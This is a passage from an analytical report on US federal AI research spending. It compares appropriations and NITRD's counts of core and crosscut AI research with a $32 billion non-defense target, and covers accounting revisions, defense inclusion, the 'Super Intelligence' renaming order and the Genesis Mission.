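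In June 2026 the same House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write the resource into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The vote shows the idea has support from both parties, but even if the bill passed, the resource would still depend on appropriations.

The AI Safety Institute at NIST is the clearest example of how much larger the target was than ordinary appropriations. In January 2024 the same four senators had asked appropriators for $10 million to establish it, according to Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). An FY2025 bill would have met the Biden administration's full request for the institute, MeriTalk reported, but Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead.

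The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the FY2026 agreement, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, including up to $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. That maximum was no more than the senators had first requested for the institute in their letter two years earlier.

The center's supporters in the House now want more money for it. A bill that the Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year for the center. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favored an increase but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

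The Energy Department's advanced computing program did best. Congress raised its funding by nearly 8 percent, from $1.036 billion in FY2025 to $1.116 billion in FY2026. The FY2026 total was higher than the President or either chamber had first proposed. The program also pays for much besides AI, including supercomputers for other sciences. Even if the entire $80 million increase had gone to AI, it would have covered about 0.3 percent of the gap to the $32 billion target.

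The regional Tech Hubs have had more difficulty getting funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $100 million for them for FY2025, according to its summary, and $60 million for FY2026, which it said would fund up to four grants to carry out hubs' plans. The first proposal lapsed with the rest of the FY2025 bill. In FY2026 the hubs shared $400 million with all the other assistance programs of the Economic Development Administration, which runs them. The President's FY2027 budget would close that agency, while the Senate committee would give the agency's assistance programs about $358 million.

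### Why the regular process could not produce $32 billion

Congress does not set a total for AI research. Each agency plans its own research, and nine of the twelve annual spending bills fund the agencies that do most of it. Even within the NSF, Congress does not usually set an amount for each research field. To reach $32 billion, several groups of appropriators would have had to make large increases at the same time, each within its own spending limit.

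Those limits are tight in the bill that funds the NSF, NIST and NASA, which totaled $82.6 billion in FY2026, including $37.1 billion for the Department of Justice. If appropriators had put $10 billion of the AI increase into this bill, they would have more than doubled the NSF's budget or taken the money from the FBI, federal prisons, weather forecasting or space exploration.

Moving money from other research would not have been much easier. The $91.9 billion for all non-defense research in FY2025 covered medicine, space, energy and agriculture, among other fields, and $32 billion would have been about 35 percent of it. Health research accounted for $46.6 billion of the total. Taking $29 billion from the other fields to protect health would have cut their funding by nearly two-thirds. Few supporters of AI research would have wanted that, since many of the applications they hope for are in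 those fields.

Repeated delays made large increases harder still, since research agencies have spent much of the time since the roadmap under continuing resolutions.

### How much the 2024 election mattered

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, so Schumer could no longer decide which bills came to a vote. The new President wanted much less civilian research. The Congressional Research Service described the FY2026 request as signaling a shift of research money from civilian agencies to the military. The request protected AI research at the NSF but cut the agency's total, and it did not include new money on the scale the senators had proposed.

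The election clearly contributed to the collapse of the AI package in December 2024, since Schumer and Dowdall both connect the two. It also brought in a president who refused even $234 million in emergency research money. This suggests he would have refused a much larger emergency fund for AI, but that is not certain, because AI was one of the few fields his budgets favored.

The election is much less likely to have kept AI research from getting $32 billion a year. Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House throughout 2024, but the Senate committee proposed only 5.4 percent more for the NSF, less than President Biden had requested. A different result might have brought several more years of moderate growth, but neither party's appropriators had proposed adding anything close to $29 billion a year for AI.

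## How far short spending fell, and how it is counted

In FY2025 the federal government spent an estimated $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research, about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission wanted for that year. For FY2026, the target year for the $32 billion, the published count includes only the President's request of about $2.2 billion. These figures depend heavily on what agencies classify as AI, but no reasonable way of counting brings them near the target.

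### How the government counts AI research

Congress sets no total for AI research, so the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across the government, estimates how much of the agencies' work was AI. According to NITRD, the count began with the FY2020 budget request, after an executive order directed agencies to account for AI research in a standard way. The White House publishes the results in a yearly supplement to the President's budget.

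NITRD divides computing research into twelve categories, one of which is AI. Research in that category is called "core" AI and includes machine learning, general methods for machine vision and chips designed for neural networks. The "crosscut" is the AI share of research in the other eleven categories, such as robotics, cybersecurity and data analysis. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts core AI at $2.36 billion in FY2025 and the crosscut at $1.83 billion, totaling $4.19 billion. The AI column in the main tables excludes the crosscut, which is more than two-fifths of the total.

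The crosscut is much less precise than its decimal places suggest. For FY2024, the NSF counted almost exactly 50 percent of its robotics research as AI, along with 40 percent of its work on human-computer interaction, 30 percent of its large-scale data research and 20 percent of its work on networked physical systems. Such round percentages look like rules of thumb rather than totals added up from individual projects.

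Changing the share of spending counted as AI can also change the total, even if the research stays the same. For FY2025 the NSF raised that share from 10 to 20 percent in three categories, two for high-capability computing and one for software, which added about $43 million to the count. The NSF's AI total across its programs rose by 24 percent that year, although its computing research as a whole shrank by 3 percent. The higher shares may well be more accurate, since AI has spread through most of computer science, but raising them did not add any funding.

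Official counts can differ even on whether funding is going up or down. The administration requested $655 million for AI research at the NSF in FY2026, which by its own figures was a small increase on FY2024. NITRD puts the same request at $517 million, 37 percent less than in FY2024.

### The commission's path and reported spending

The table compares the commission's path with NITRD's count. The percentages use the figures without defense.

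| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Reported AI research, all agencies | Without the Defense Department | Share of path | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | $1.50 billion | | Request |
| 2022 | $2 billion | | about $1.7 billion | about 85% | Request |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.12 billion | $2.47 billion | 62% | Actual |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.91 billion | $3.11 billion | 39% | Actual |
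| 2025 | $16 billion | $4.19 billion | $3.34 billion | 21% | Estimate |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.82 billion | $2.19 billion | 7% | Request |

The figures in the first two rows are the least reliable. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* lists the FY2021 request as $912 million for core AI and $590.5 million for crosscut. The FY2022 figure is inferred from GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022), which reported a request of $1.8 billion for FY2023, nearly 6 percent more than the year before. That $1.8 billion is close to actual core spending in FY2023 ($1.91 billion) but far below total spending, so it may exclude the crosscut. If so, the government was closer to the path in FY2022 than the table suggests, and perhaps above it.

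The shortfall grew mainly because the commission's recommended spending doubled each year. Reported non-defense spending rose by 35 percent between FY2023 and FY2025, but the commission wanted it to quadruple. Over the five years the commission's recommendation covered, reported non-defense spending totaled roughly $13 billion, or $14 billion if FY2026 spending matched the previous year's, compared with the $62 billion the commission wanted.

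### Taking out defense

About a fifth of NITRD's total each year is military. The FY2025 total included $531 million from the Defense Department and $324 million from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which is part of the department but reports separately. Counting both would raise FY2025 spending from 21 to 26 percent of the path's level for that year.

The mistake is easy to make because NITRD calls the count "nondefense" on the same page where it lists several defense agencies as contributors. The label was probably accurate at first. GovWin noted that the FY2023 supplement included new reporting of AI research by the Defense Department, and NITRD seems to have kept the old description after the department joined. Totals from before and after the department joined are therefore not strictly comparable.

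The table's non-defense figures also include some defense-related spending, because they count the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose AI research came to about $86 million in FY2025. Without it, non-defense spending that year falls to $3.25 billion, or 20 percent of the path.

Supplemental money, which Congress provides outside the regular yearly bills, is also counted inconsistently, though the amounts are small compared with a gap of many billions of dollars. The FY2023 figure in the table excludes about $85 million of it, while the FY2024 figure includes $78 million for core AI at the NSF and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One edition of the government's report lists a $47.5 million FDA supplement under FY2023, and the next edition lists it under FY2024.

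The count excludes classified programs, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*. Most classified AI research is presumably for the military or the intelligence agencies, so little of it would count toward a non-defense target.

### The $3.3 billion figure for FY2025

NITRD's website lists $3.3 billion for federal AI research in FY2025, labeled "nondefense." The figure comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), and it has two problems.

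President Biden requested $3,316 million, 6.5 percent more than the FY2024 request, but Congress did not enact his budget.

The request also included defense. The table of AI budgets in section 2.1.2 of the supplement lists DARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Space Force and several other defense offices. Their budgets total $676 million, so the non-defense request was only $2.64 billion.

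The later estimate of non-defense spending in FY2025 is $3.34 billion, so the familiar figure is about right, but only by coincidence, because it measures something else. Non-defense spending in FY2023 was about $2.5 billion, so the senators were asking for nearly a thirteenfold increase. Most people discussed a tenfold increase because commentators used a FY2023 figure of "about $3 billion" when the senators published their roadmap. That figure matches the total with defense included.

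### Why FY2024 grew after it was over

In November 2024 the government put AI research funding for FY2024 at $2.98 billion, based on enacted appropriations. In May 2026 it reported the actual figure as $3.91 billion. The fiscal year had ended before the first figure was published, so the $934 million increase could not have come from later additions by Congress. The table shows where the increase appeared, in millions of dollars.

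| Agency | Enacted, as reported in 2024 | Actual, as reported in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, without nuclear security | 183.3 | 407.5 | +224.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 602.6 | 824.9 | +222.3 |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | +209.9 |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 367.9 | 483.3 | +115.4 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 50.6 | 135.6 | +85.0 |
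| All others | 712.9 | 789.9 | +77.0 |
| Total | 2,977.5 | 3,911.3 | +933.8 |

The National Science and Technology Council says gaps of this kind arise because agencies receive more good proposals in high-priority fields than they expected, and fund more of them. This explanation fits the NSF fairly well, since it had spent $773 million on AI in FY2023. The $603 million reported for FY2024 therefore looks like a low forecast that the agency later corrected.

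It does not fit the National Institutes of Health, where core AI research fell slightly, from $293 million to $290 million. The whole increase was in the crosscut, and most of it came from one category, large-scale data. The institutes classed 30.5 percent of large-scale data research as AI in the earlier report and 40.3 percent in the later one, while total funding for that research barely changed, at about $1.3 billion. Each report applies its percentage to all three years it covers, which suggests that the institutes revised an estimate instead of starting different projects. The revision alone added about $130 million.

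At the Energy Department, the core AI figure rose from $158 million to $292 million and the crosscut figure from about $26 million to $116 million. Some of this growth may be real, because the department was moving its supercomputing programs toward AI at the time. Supplemental money accounts for less than a tenth of the overall increase.

The apparent growth in spending between FY2023 and FY2024 is doubtful. The actual figures show a rise of 25 percent, but the 2024 supplement, which took both years' figures from the same round of reporting, shows a fall of 5 percent. NITRD's count cannot show how much of the apparent growth came from the relabeling that the commission had warned against.

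### FY2026 is still only a request

No enacted total for FY2026 appears to exist yet. The National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 supplement still used the President's request from a year earlier. The actual figure for FY2023 came out about 14 months after the year ended, and the one for FY2024 after about 20 months, so the actual figure for FY2026 will probably come out between late 2027 and mid-2028.

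The 7 percent in the table is almost certainly too low. It is based on the President's request, which included deep cuts that Congress mostly rejected. Requests also tend to be lower than what agencies later report. The estimate for FY2025, for example, is 26 percent above that year's request.

A better guess is that FY2026 spending was close to the FY2025 level of $3.34 billion, or 10 percent of the target. If agencies shifted money toward AI and reported 26 percent more, the total would be $4.2 billion, or 13 percent of the target.

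### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NITRD has done so on at least part of its website. Its working group on AI research is now the Super Intelligence R&D group, and it describes its dashboard as covering "nondefense SI R&D investments", still using the inaccurate word "nondefense".

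The change has not affected what NITRD counts. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which is the same as the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. The new name therefore covers ordinary machine learning as well as systems that surpass people. All the figures in the table also predate the order.

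The statutory definition could still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to say whether it should replace the current one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kratsios also chairs the council that publishes the count. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, reported spending could fall sharply without any agency cutting a grant, and a broader one could raise it.

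### What else might count

Because it is unclear what counts as AI research, a useful check is to count all federal computing research as AI, including supercomputers, wireless networks, cybersecurity, chip design and medical databases. This spending came to $11.6 billion in FY2025, or $8.1 billion without the Defense Department and DARPA. The $32 billion target was nearly four times the non-defense amount.

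The check also partly allows for the senators' broader term, "AI innovation". The items on their list outside computing research, such as technology hubs and election security grants, were far too small to make up the missing $24 billion. Federal Budget IQ found that reported funding for computing research, including defense, grew by about 6 percent a year from FY2021 to the FY2025 request. At that rate, funding for all computing research would take about 17 years to grow from $11.6 billion to $32 billion.

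The Genesis Mission is the most plausible source of money that NITRD's figures miss. The President launched this Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI by executive order on 24 November 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. That was more than six months after the FY2026 request went to Congress. Giella reported that six of the twelve Office of Science projects in one recent round of awards have "AI" in their names, including a system of AI agents for studying what lies underground. Work like this would fit the senators' idea of AI innovation and at least partly fit NITRD's crosscut.

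In July 2026 the mission was linked to a figure of $5 billion. How much this adds depends on whether the money is new and how many years it covers. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and the Energy Department's research budget did not grow in FY2026. Unless the money came from outside the regular appropriations bills, a large new program would have had to draw mostly on existing funds.

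Spending falls far short of the target even on the most generous assumption about the $5 billion. If all of it had been new non-defense research money for FY2026, the total would have been about $8.3 billion, or 26 percent of the target. If it had been spread over five years, the total would have been about $4.3 billion, or 14 percent. If it was mostly a new label for work that the national laboratories were already doing, it would have added almost nothing.

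Large military contracts for AI do not count toward the target, which covers only non-defense spending, even if they fund research. Contracts to supply the armed forces with software or computing are also purchases rather than research. The announced value of a military contract is often a ceiling that the government may never reach.
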